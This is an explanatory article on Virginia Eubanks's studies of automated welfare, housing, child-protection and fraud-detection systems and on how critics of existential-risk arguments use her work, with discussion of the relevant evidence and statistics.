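# Virginia Eubanks's work in the debate between AI ethics and AI safety

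## What did Virginia Eubanks find about automated systems and poor people?

Virginia Eubanks is an American political scientist and reporter whose 2018 book, *Automating Inequality*, describes how government software treats poor people in the United States. The book has become a reference point in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics here means research and advocacy centred on harms that AI and automated systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and wrongful denial of services. AI safety is research and advocacy centred on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Many people in AI safety prioritise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The book documents losses suffered by named people, and critics of existential-risk arguments cite such evidence when they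 say that policy should start from harms already happening.

Eubanks was a welfare-rights organiser for 15 years. In *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023), a UVA Data Points podcast interview recorded in 2019, she traces her research to a project with about 90 poor and working-class women at a residential YWCA in her home town of Troy, New York. It was participatory research, in which community members help choose the questions and work on them with the researcher. She first believed that the women's problem was a lack of access to technology. After two years, they told her that her questions had nothing to do with their lives.

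For the book, she interviewed more than 100 people, including software designers, administrators and legal aid lawyers, but she began each case with the people who saw themselves as targets. She calls public assistance a low-rights environment, a setting where few expect the authorities to respect people's rights. A mother may refuse to give the state her data, but then she gets no food stamps, and if she cannot feed her children, she risks an investigation for neglect. Interviews like these can show how a system fails and how the failure harms people, but not how often it happens.

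### Indiana: from families to tasks

In 2006 Indiana's governor signed a ten-year contract worth more than a billion dollars with a group of companies, including IBM, to automate eligibility decisions for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance. Until then about 1,500 local caseworkers had each looked after a set of families and helped them through the rules. The state moved those caseworkers into privately run regional call centres, often 50 or 100 miles from where they lived, and put applications online. A workflow system assigned workers single tasks from a queue, so no one person was responsible for a family's file. Eubanks describes the technology as simple, consisting of online forms, eligibility rules and a queue.

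Eubanks told Knowledge at Wharton that if the applicant, the state or the contractor made a small mistake on a long form, the applicant would now be denied for failing to cooperate, with no help finding the mistake.

Omega Young, an African American woman from Evansville, missed a telephone appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. She tried to let the office know, but the state cut off her coverage for failure to cooperate, and she also lost her free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009. Eubanks told NPR that Young won her appeal the day after her death and the state restored all her benefits. Her family does not blame the state for her death but believes she suffered needlessly while fighting the system.

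In the first three years of the project, Indiana denied more than a million applications, roughly 350,000 (54%) more than in the previous three years. This before-and-after comparison covers only one state and cannot by itself show what caused the increase. A deep recession began in December 2007, and if more people applied, any system would have refused more of them. The count also includes both wrongful and correct denials. Indiana privatised the work, centralised it and moved it online at the same time, so even an estimate that corrected for these problems would measure the combined effect of those changes, not the effect of the software alone.

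The reasons for the denials are better evidence than their number, because a recession does not explain them. Most people who lost assistance lost it for failure to cooperate, often because they had missed an appointment or a signature on a hundred-page form, according to CITP Blog's *Automating Inequality*, a set of notes from Eubanks's book launch. The governor himself cancelled the contract three years in, so Indiana has not run this system since 2009.

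### Los Angeles: a score for scarce housing

When Eubanks was discussing the book, Los Angeles had about 58,000 homeless people, three-quarters of them without shelter, and very little housing to offer. The Coordinated Entry System, an electronic registry that dates from 2013, was meant to first help those in most danger. Homeless people answer a survey, and the system turns their answers into a score that ranks them by vulnerability. The ranking helps determine who gets housing when a place becomes available.

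The survey asks intimate and sometimes incriminating questions about unprotected sex, carrying drugs for money, open warrants and thoughts of self-harm. Eubanks found that 168 agencies could see the responses and that the police could get some of the information through an oral request, without a warrant. Gary Boatwright, a homeless man she interviewed, felt that the survey asked him to criminalise himself in return for slightly better odds of a home. Perversely, time in jail could lower a person's score because it counted as housing, even though people who stay on the street longer are more likely to go to jail.

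Eubanks gives a count of denials for Indiana, but she does not show how many people the Los Angeles score wrongly passed over, so it is hard to say whether the ranking did worse than a waiting list or a caseworker's discretion would have. She does document the burdens of taking part, which people bore whether or not they got housing. Los Angeles probably still runs some form of coordinated entry in 2026, since federal homelessness funding has long required it, but it is unclear how much of the survey she described is still in use.

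### Allegheny County: predicting removal

Researchers have studied the third case, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the most. The tool is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that scores a person or family by the estimated chance of a future event. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain how it works in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

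When someone reports a family, the county must investigate if the allegation meets the state's legal definition of abuse, whatever the tool's score. The other reports mostly allege neglect. For these, a call screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. For each child in the home, the model estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest of the children's scores, on a scale from 1 to 20. If that score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees to drop the case. The investigators who later visit the home do not see the score.

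The model therefore predicts what officials and judges will do, which is only a stand-in for abuse. Allegheny County DHS describes the score less precisely on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

Eubanks writes that the tool confuses "parenting-while-poor with poor parenting". Its score draws on families' use of public services. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county's data warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, covering public benefits, mental health care, drug and alcohol treatment, jail and child welfare. A parent who pays for a private therapist or clinic leaves no such record. Past contact with child protection also counts, even when nothing came of it. Eubanks describes Angel and Patrick, a working-class couple who had once failed to pay for an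 antibiotic for their daughter. An anonymous caller reported them several times, and investigators cleared them, but each report stayed on file. They live in fear that the model will mark them as a danger to their own child.

### The digital poorhouse

Eubanks described Indiana as the worst of her three cases. She told UVA Data Points that she chose the Los Angeles and Allegheny County systems because they were "some of the best tools we have". Their designers had been largely open about how the tools worked and had placed them in public agencies that voters can hold to account, and some had involved the intended users in the design. If even these tools harmed poor people, careless engineering could not be the only cause.

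Her explanation is that databases, eligibility systems and risk scores form a "digital poorhouse", which continues the work of the nineteenth-century poorhouses where American counties lodged people who needed relief. In a talk that Harvard Law School reported, she argued that with the poorhouse the country made "moral diagnosis", the sorting of the deserving from the undeserving, the first task of public aid, rather than "building universal floors under everyone". She dates the digital version to the late 1960s and early 1970s. By then the welfare-rights movement had won poor families legal protection against openly discriminatory rules, and a recession was squeezing budgets. Administrators who could no longer turn people away on the old grounds commissioned computer systems. Access to benefits fell almost at once. The timing suggests that the computers may have contributed, but it doesn't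 separate their effect from those of the recession and a political backlash in the same years.

On this view, a better tool does not help much, because it does the same job more smoothly. The designers Eubanks met all described their systems as triage, a way to divide too little help among too many people. She replies that the shortage is a political decision, and that a score lets officials avoid facing that decision, which she calls an "empathy override". She also doubts that good intentions last. When she asked the academics behind the Allegheny tool what would happen if a harsher administration took over, they said they would try to get a contract clause giving them the right to object.

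Accuracy figures cannot refute this argument, because it is about what the state owes poor people. It fits some of her cases better than others. Los Angeles would not need to rank anyone if it had enough housing. But Allegheny County would still have to decide which reports to investigate, however much money it had, because an investigation is itself an intrusion that can end with a child in foster care. It is fair to ask whether the model makes those decisions better or worse.

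### The dispute over the Allegheny tool

Allegheny County published a reply to Eubanks on 31 January 2018. In an earlier version of its web page, the county's DHS summarized the reply by saying that her piece had "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) answered on her own website two weeks later.

The county objected that she had wrongly described the tool as targeting poor families. She quoted one of its senior officials, Erin Dalton, who had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor." She added that, on her reading of the county's statement, receiving public services raised the score for 55% of families. This implies that it lowered the score or did not change it for the other 45%. Outsiders could not check further because the county had released the list of variables but not their weights.

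The county also denied that a high score "automatically triggers" an investigation. Eubanks argued that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county's own web page supports her, since it said that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated". Finally, Eubanks treated the county's figure that 30% of the highest-risk cases proved baseless as an unacceptable error rate. This argument is weaker, because the model predicts removal over two years, and a child can face that risk even when the current allegation is unfounded. The figure does mean that many families came under suspicion because of baseless complaints.

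The county defended the tool by pointing out that, before it was introduced, human screeners had been dropping 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These figures are weaker evidence than they look if the risk levels come from the model itself, as seems likely, because screeners who disagree with a model will always look wrong when judged by its scores. An ethical review before the launch approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives.

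Later researchers have mostly asked about race. Over half of the county's reports involve a Black child, though only 13.5% of its population is Black. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that after the county began using the tool, it investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Cheng and colleagues then compared screeners' decisions with those the model would have made alone. After county staff told the researchers that their data contained errors, they reran all their analyses on corrected files. The table shows the share of children whose cases went to investigation, as reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

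| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The model on its own would have more than doubled the gap, but the workers prevented that by overriding it. The gap was no wider with the tool than it had been without it. The correction also reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the model was more accurate than the workers, 51.0% to 46.5%. In the second, the workers were more accurate, 50.4% to 48.4%, and the team withdrew any claim about which was better.

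Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody proposed running the tool without people. They compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after its introduction, between 2010 and 2019. Reports involving Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool cut that difference by 3.3 points, or by 3.1 points among reports with the same risk score. The racial gap in removals from home within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, although that estimate is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

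These results call for caution, partly because two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The racial gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, except among the highest-risk cases. In that group the tool also raised the rate of investigation, so some of the narrowing probably came from investigating more white families. A county summary of a commissioned evaluation, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), also reports smaller racial differences, but attributes them to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

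The best evidence on whether such a tool protects children comes from Colorado. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one large county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from a similar model only for households randomly assigned to the treatment group. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in that group (p = 0.068, just short of significance at the usual 5% level). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of investigations did not rise, and workers did not simply follow the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to what had changed in the home.

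That is a real benefit, and Eubanks's account barely acknowledges the possibility. It is less certain how far the benefit would extend to Pittsburgh, because the Colorado teams were free to ignore the score and no default sent high-scoring families to investigation. Black children made up about 4% of the sample, or some 170 children, so the trial provides little evidence about race. The study is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

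Eubanks's main charge, however, was about poverty, and much less research has tested it. None of the racial comparisons in Allegheny tests whether the tool leads to more investigations of families because they have used public services. The Colorado trial comes closest to testing this. Among families already reported, Grimon and Mills found no sign that those on food stamps faced more investigations than others, with or without the tool. But when they simulated decisions by the model alone, low-income children came under more scrutiny than when people made the final decision. So her worry about the data looks justified, and so does the county's reply that people, not the model, make the decisions. How well this protects families depends on how free screeners are to disagree with the score, which is why Eubanks objected in 2018 to the county's reported plan to restrict their discretion.

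In 2023, auditors from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit of statisticians, found that the model could rate a household as riskier because a person with a disability lived there. They also found that the county could have built the tool, or presented its results, in less discriminatory ways with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The county never answered a request for comments on the findings, according to the ACLU of Florida. Some of the predictors are facts about the past that parents cannot change, and the auditors wrote that these have the effect of "casting permanent suspicion" (quoted in HRDAG 2023). Angel and Patrick had described the same fear to Eubanks years earlier. In a 2022 investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the Associated Press found that the county does not let families or their lawyers know their scores.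 Families therefore cannot contest them. Allegheny County still uses the tool in 2026 and advises other places that are considering one.

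## What has Eubanks herself said about the dangers of AI?

Eubanks talks about AI mainly as something governments use on people who are in no position to refuse it. She does not mention human extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety in three long recordings: her 2019 conversation with UVA Data Points, a 2020 podcast interview (PolicyViz's *Episode #181*), and an October 2022 lecture in Brisbane for the Australian Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (*Policing Insecurity*, 2022). All three predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the open letters of 2023 that brought extinction risk into wide public debate. She may have taken a position since, in an interview or on her 2026 book tour. Her silence in these recordings is not evidence that she either dismisses or accepts the risk.

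### Future puzzles and present harms

Eubanks came closest to addressing the debate between AI ethics and AI safety when she spoke to PolicyViz. She used the familiar puzzle of whether a self-driving car should hit a cyclist or a box of puppies if it must hit one of them. She called the question important, but complained that people who discuss technology policy dwell on possible future problems "instead of just going and talking to people" about what is happening to them now. She said future problems are "beautiful puzzles" that people like to think about.

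Eubanks was criticizing a habit, so someone could agree with her and still think that a particular future danger is grave. She did not accuse anyone of raising future dangers to hide present ones. Later in the interview, when the host asked whether she was optimistic, she mentioned a "potentially world ending catastrophe", but she was describing the state of the world a few months into the pandemic, not AI.

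Eubanks also says that the most intrusive systems first reach people in low-rights environments, such as welfare offices and migrant communities, though new gadgets may reach the rich first. Her view recalls a line credited to the novelist William Gibson, that the future has already arrived but is unevenly distributed. In 2000 a young mother on public assistance, whom Eubanks calls Dorothy Allen, told her about the electronic card that had replaced paper food stamps. Allen's caseworker could see every purchase and asked why she shopped at the corner store when the supermarket was cheaper. Allen told Eubanks that middle-class people should pay attention, because they were next. Eubanks has repeated the story for years.

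If she is right, talking to welfare claimants is one way to study what everyone else will face later. She doesn't say how many such systems later spread, though, and one of her own historical examples suggests the opposite. She told UVA Data Points that when the law stopped medical schools from taking middle-class corpses out of graveyards, the state gave them bodies from the poorhouse instead, so only the better-off were protected. Either way, the pattern concerns tools that officials already have, and it offers little guidance about a kind of AI that nobody has yet built.

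### "Politics, pretending it's not politics"

Eubanks thinks a new computer system carries on the policies of the agency that installs it. She told UVA Data Points that people instead treat such systems like the monolith in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a black slab that arrives from space with no history and changes everything. She sees the danger in "politics, pretending it's not politics", not in technology itself. She argues that officials decide speed and savings matter more than dignity or fairness, and the software makes their decision look like a technical upgrade. In February 2022, she told the Spanish magazine El País Semanal that technology gives us an excuse not to face social problems that are becoming more critical.

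In January 2018 Eubanks proposed a kind of Hippocratic oath for data scientists. They would ask whether a system increases the self-determination of poor and working people, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at somebody else.

She has also asked whether designers could build "kill switches" into their tools, so that a later government could not use the tools for purposes the designers find repugnant. She raised this after the academics behind the Allegheny tool told her they would rely on a contract clause to prevent such use. In AI safety, an off-switch usually means a way to stop a system that acts against its operators, whereas Eubanks wants a way to stop the operators. She is not sure this is possible, and her doubt seems reasonable, since an agency that owns a model and its data can usually rebuild the model.

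Eubanks supports some uses of software in public services. She praised mRelief, a Chicago organisation whose app helps people apply for food stamps. In New York, she said, applicants answer about 20 screens of intimate questions and send everything to the state before they know whether they qualify. The app holds the answers anonymously, checks whether the person is likely to be eligible, and only then asks whether to release the answers. She added that a state able to build systems that turn people away could use the same skills to find people who are missing out.

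In Brisbane, a student asked Eubanks how far governments should use algorithms. She replied that in some settings they never should, because the records are too biased for any amount of cleaning to help. She recalled a 2019 debate in New Zealand with a philosopher who had reviewed the ethics of the Allegheny tool. He agreed with her about American policing but not about child protection, which he saw as a supportive service. She answered that parents under investigation do get real help, but are also terrified of losing their children.

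That is a good reason to hold child protection to the standards of policing. But it does not show that biased records must make decisions more biased, since the racial gap in Allegheny County's investigations narrowed somewhat once screeners had the tool and could overrule it. Eubanks also argues that even an unbiased system could cut millions of people off from benefits they need, so she thinks campaigns for fairer algorithms ask too little.

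### Old debts and tracked carers

Since 2018, she has reported mostly on simple technology. On a visit to Australia in March 2019, she learned about Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often for debts they did not owe. She went home to look for something similar and reported her findings in the Guardian.

Dreama Richardson, a 72-year-old woman in Illinois, received a letter in September 2018 saying that the state had overpaid her about $4,100 in cash assistance and food stamps in 1988 and 1989. The state's reason was that her teenage daughter had been earning money at a Taco Bell. The daughter had not been living with her at the time, and Richardson's ex-husband signed an affidavit confirming this. The state produced no evidence at the hearing because it no longer had the paperwork. The hearing officer still ruled for the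 state, on the grounds that Richardson should have appealed within 90 days of a notice sent in 1989, which she says she never saw. The federal government could then take the money out of her Social Security, her only income.

Illinois's Department of Human Services was sending about 23,000 such notices a year. Eubanks does not know how many were wrong. Her case shows how an entry can remain in a database after every document that might disprove it is gone.

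In 2021 Eubanks went to Arkansas, which had just begun using an app to track home carers paid through Medicaid. Federal law requires states to have a system like this. The app records when and where a carer starts and finishes work, and raises an alert if that happens too far from the client's home. Melissa Harvill is paid to care for her partner, Kevin Hoover, for part of each day. She used to take him to therapy or to see friends and fit her paid hours around the trip. Harvill told Eubanks that they now have to be at home when she clocks in and out, and the couple joked about living inside an invisible dog fence.

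The state replied that the alerts were only informational and that carers would still be paid for time spent elsewhere. But in a 2020 survey of clients and carers in 36 states by the National Council on Independent Living, an advocacy group, a third said they stayed at home more because they feared a fraud flag or a delay in wages. Eubanks's second question for data scientists is useful here, though it fits Hoover's case better than Harvill's, because many employers track delivery drivers by GPS, while few people would accept a government app that recorded how far they had gone from their own front door.

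### California's fraud flags

In the Brisbane lecture, Eubanks said that California's Employment Development Department had hired Pondera Solutions to review 10 million unemployment claims. Pondera's software flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, the department stopped paying all of them, and 600,000 proved legitimate. She called this a false positive rate of 55% and said the system was "less accurate than flipping a coin".

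The three figures match those in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, but some of the details around them are wrong. The transcript dates the contract to December 2022, two months after she spoke, but the review took place in December 2020. She also credits the 600,000 figure to the governor's "strike team". The team's leaders, Richardson and Pahlka, published their findings in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* in September 2020, before the review began.

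The software flagged more than the 1.1 million claims. *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians* (2021), a press release from the governor's emergency services office, Cal OES, put the total at 3.5 million. The department had already disqualified about 1.9 million of these, and on 26 December it stopped payment on 1.4 million more. It later told 1.1 million people in that last group to verify their identity, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* (2021).

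The 55% is the share of those flags that were wrong (600,000 of 1.1 million), which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is instead the share of legitimate claims that the software flags. If all of the roughly 8.9 million remaining claims were legitimate, the software flagged 600,000 of 9.5 million legitimate claims, or about 6%. Undetected fraud would raise that figure a little, but it would reach 55% only if almost nine in ten claims were fraudulent.

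The comparison with a coin fails for a related reason. Eubanks put fraud at about 5% of claims. Tossing a coin for each of 10 million claims would flag 5 million, and 95% of those flags would be wrong, because 95% of claims are legitimate. The coin's share of wrong flags rises as fraud becomes rarer, and it would match the software's 55% only if 45% of claims were fraudulent.

More than 55% of the flags may have been wrong, because the other 500,000 people had only failed to prove who they were. By February 2021 about 454,000 people had never opened the email asking them to do so, and the Legislative Analyst's Office warns that some honest claimants had probably given up or had no benefits left to claim. But for the software to do as badly as the coin, assuming 5% fraud, no more than 55,000 of the 1.1 million claims could have been fraudulent.

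The 5% estimate is shaky too, because Eubanks counted all 500,000 unverified claims as fraud and assumed there was none among the rest. In January 2021 the state said that 9.7% of the benefits it had paid during the pandemic were fraudulent and that it was investigating another 17% (Pacific Coast Business Times, *State ups unemployment fraud estimate into tens of billions*, 2021). Most of this was in temporary federal programmes, as Eubanks said of pandemic fraud generally. In California's regular programme, the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraud probably affects less than 1% of claims. Even if 27% of all claims had been fraudulent, 73% of the claims the coin flagged would have been legitimate.

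The software correctly passed over millions of people, but that didn't help the 600,000 with legitimate claims whose payments the department stopped without warning. They went several weeks without the money. The average state benefit was about $330 a week, so three missed weeks cost someone already out of work roughly $1,000.

The decision to stop payments first and check afterwards also came from the department, not the software. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that the department could have given people 30 days' notice to prove their identity. Many of the 600,000 would then have lost nothing, even with the same flags. The state would have paid some fraudsters for another month, but officials could have weighed that cost openly. This supports Eubanks's view that the danger lies in political choices, and is better evidence for it than her error rate.

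The strike team's report supports her on another point. Richardson and Pahlka described "a culture of allowing fear for fraud to trump all other considerations". Between May and July 2020, the department sent nearly 1.4 million claims to its staff for manual processing, mostly to check identities, sometimes only because of a middle initial. Of the 183,167 cases in its identity database for those months, staff judged 804 (0.44%) to involve impostors. The report misprints this percentage as 0.04%.

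Eubanks quotes this diagnosis but does not mention that Richardson and Pahlka's remedy was more automation. They wanted a better automated identity check for every claimant, and calculated that the department could keep up if it processed 94% of claims without staff, instead of about 60%. Much of the delay in California came from sending too many claims to staff, whereas in Indiana people had lost benefits after the state took caseworkers away from families.

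### Her recent work

Eubanks's memoir *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*, published in August 2026, is about caring for her partner after a violent assault left him with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to a Forum Network event notice of the same name (2026).

Eubanks returns to automation in *Not a Number*, a collection of sixteen first-person oral histories that she edited with Andrea Quijada, an educator in Albuquerque. Haymarket Books is due to publish it on 26 January 2027. The University of Pittsburgh, which hosts a lecture by Eubanks on the project, says the accounts come from five years of interviews in nine countries, including Kenya, Finland and Indonesia. María Medina, in Colombia, lost health care and income support when a change to a classification algorithm meant she no longer counted as poor. In Uganda, administrators refused John Otajar an old-age benefit because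 they had recorded his date of birth incorrectly.

The range of countries helps test whether the problems Eubanks described in her first book on the subject are specific to American welfare. Otajar's case suggests that an ordinary clerical error can do as much damage as an algorithm. The book ends with practical help for claimants, including a guide to appeal hearings and tips for working out whether an agency used AI in their case.

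## How is her work used against existential-risk arguments?

Critics of existential-risk arguments point to the same kind of harm Eubanks documented, though they do not always name her. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made one of the clearest of these arguments in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype," an essay in the February 2024 issue of *Scientific American*.

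Hanna and Bender were answering a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of industry leaders had signed it. Hanna and Bender call that danger imaginary. They write that the real threats include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They end by urging policymakers to rely on research into what happens when institutions hand authority to automated systems, including "the disempowerment of the poor". The phrase could summarize Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, but they mention neither the book nor its author.

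Human Rights Watch's *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About*, an article for the website Lawfare, is closer still to Eubanks's subject but does not name her either. It appeared soon after European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had recently warned that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", while his government was using an algorithm to calculate Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment. Human Rights Watch had found that the algorithm was prone to miscalculating people's incomes and paying them too little, which left families hungry or behind on the rent.

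The article's American example is an Arkansas algorithm that replaced nurses' judgments of how much home care disabled and older people needed. When the state introduced the algorithm, it also cut the weekly limit on care from 56 hours to 46. Legal Aid of Arkansas successfully challenged the algorithm in 2017, and the state set up a new one whose results officials had to check, but the arbitrary cuts continued. A 71-year-old woman who sued over the cut to her care said she had gone hungry and missed medical appointments. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the 2017 case, told Human Rights Watch that trying to fix an algorithm can distract from fixing the policy behind it. Eubanks makes the same argument about triage.

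Data & Society, a New York research institute, does name Eubanks in *Beyond the Rhetoric of Algorithmic Solutionism*, published a week before her book came out in January 2018. The text is about public services rather than existential risk, and it uses her cases to argue that the problem is how governments deploy technology, not the technology itself.

### "AI" or "automation"?

Indiana's system was so simple that one could fairly ask why it counts as evidence about AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term that covers unrelated technologies, and they prefer to talk about automation. They sort what companies sell as AI into five kinds: systems that make decisions about people, classify inputs, recommend things, transcribe or translate, and generate text and images. Software that allocates social benefits belongs to the first kind. On this view, a state's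 benefits system and ChatGPT both belong in the same public debate.

This makes Eubanks's research relevant to what governments should regulate, but it weakens any inference from her cases to advanced AI. If "AI" covers more than one kind of thing, the failures of a workflow queue in Indiana are very little evidence of what a large language model can do or what its successors might do.

Bender and Hanna open their book with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Charles Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the term "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They contrast it with the cases of two Black residents of Detroit whom police arrested because of mistaken face recognition matches. Robert Williams's two young daughters watched his arrest in January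 2020. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours in February 2023.

Police in these cases trusted bad matches, with terrible results, but this does not show that the people at the forum were insincere or that the high estimates were wrong. The estimates range from 0 to 90%, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including zero.

### Present harm, priority and power

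Writers conclude from research like Eubanks's that serious harm is already happening, that policy should deal with it first, and that people should ask who controls a system before asking how capable it is. Her book supports some of these conclusions better than others.

Eubanks's work directly supports the claim that automated systems already cause harm. Omega Young's case alone refutes the view that they will only become dangerous later. But a person can accept everything in *Automating Inequality* and still believe that advanced AI might kill everyone.

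The claim about priority depends on premises from outside Eubanks's work, such as the premise that extinction is too unlikely to come first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", partly because such a system would face many physical limits. It adds that work on present problems can also reduce the larger risk. Hanna and Bender go further in Scientific American and deny that language models can reason at all, a claim that looks badly dated in 2026. Eubanks's interviews with welfare claimants have no bearing on either argument.

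Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues from fairness. In remarks that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists groups already at risk from these systems, including low-wage workers and disabled people. She says that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. Her argument does not depend on how likely extinction is, and Eubanks's account of low-rights environments helps explain why such harm is easy to ignore. But it works only against people who would wait. An AI that killed everyone would also kill welfare claimants, and someone who wants action on both problems can agree with Whittaker entirely.

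A third route is to reject the arithmetic that some advocates use. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil does this in an essay for Boston Review, quoting a calculation from the website of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In that calculation, lowering existential risk by only 1 in 10²⁰ (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) is worth 10²⁰ human lives, which makes sense only if about 10⁴⁰ future lives are at stake. No count of wrongful denials could matter against numbers this large, so critics have to reject the method instead of adding more cases.

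O'Neil objects that suffering is hard to quantify. Eubanks gives critics who make this objection some support, because her argument rests on what a state owes people rather than on how many it harms. But she does not explain why such duties should outweigh a chance of extinction. The worry about extinction also does not depend on Bostrom's numbers, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing the eight billion people now alive would alarm even someone who gave no weight to future generations.

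Her book is more useful to critics who want to start with power. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that an ethical critique of AI should begin with the concentration of power in large technology companies, and that the remedy is to work with the people whom AI harms. Eubanks's Indiana case shows why a system's capability is a poor guide to the damage it does. People lost their food and medicine because the state had given a simple queue authority over both.

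But Eubanks is concerned mostly with the state's power. Jecker and colleagues blame a profit motive, which fits IBM's part in Indiana but not Allegheny County, where a public agency commissioned and runs its own model. Breaking up the large technology companies would not change how the county investigates families.

Asking who holds power also cannot replace asking what a system can do. In each of Eubanks's cases, somebody could turn the software off, as Indiana's governor did. People in AI safety worry about systems capable enough to prevent that. If such a system existed, its abilities would help determine who held power.

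### Buolamwini, Noble and O'Neil

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, began studying the subject after face analysis software failed to detect her. As a graduate student at MIT, she had to wear a white mask to finish a class project, according to MIT Sloan's *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms*. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then measured how accurately commercial products classified faces by gender, and compared the results by skin type. The journalist Julia Angwin says their study, *Gender Shades*, shows how often such software fails to identify women of colour correctly. The arrests in Detroit involved a related but different task, searching a database for one person's face.

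Of the four researchers, Buolamwini has addressed existential risk most directly. In *Unmasking AI* (2023), she argues that prioritizing hypothetical harms over existing ones shifts resources and legislation away from people AI is already hurting. This distraction claim is about politics, so her measurements of error cannot test it. She acted on it when she met President Biden in June 2023 and, TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* reports, raised the use of face recognition and other biometrics in policing, education and health care. That October, in an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), she also challenged technology leaders who promote AI "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

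In 2011, Safiya Noble, an internet studies scholar at UCLA, entered the racial and ethnic categories of the US census into search engines, combined with words such as "girls" and "men". She told the podcast My Robot Teacher that about 80% of the first page of results for "black girls" was pornography. She attributes this to an old racist stereotype and the search companies' business model, an explanation she developed in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). The companies earn their money from advertisers, so they check that a large advertiser looks good but have no such reason to check how Black girls appear.

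Noble's warnings are mostly about products already on sale. In Wakelee-Lynch's interview, *The Questions For AI*, published around December 2025, she called chatbots some of the most dangerous products on the market, partly because they encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves. She did not mention extinction. She told My Robot Teacher that she was not swayed by promises of "what we're gonna get one day", but those were promises of benefits, and she could distrust them without dismissing predictions of disaster. In the same conversation, she compared some AI research to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and complained that scientists do such work without taking responsibility for its effects on the public.

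Noble also differs from Bender and Hanna on why technology executives sound alarmed. Bender and Hanna see the alarm as a sales technique, but Noble told UCLA Blueprint (2023) that executives were calling for regulation "because they know their systems can be dangerous" and did not know how to fix them. She still did not trust the companies to regulate themselves, and wanted governments to do it.

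In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil studied scoring systems that are opaque, damaging and used on a large scale. Her examples include personality tests that screen out job applicants and risk scores that lead judges to give longer sentences. Her Boston Review essay, "Know Thy Futurist", came out on 4 October 2017, a few months before Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, so the case for putting present harms first did not originate with Eubanks's book.

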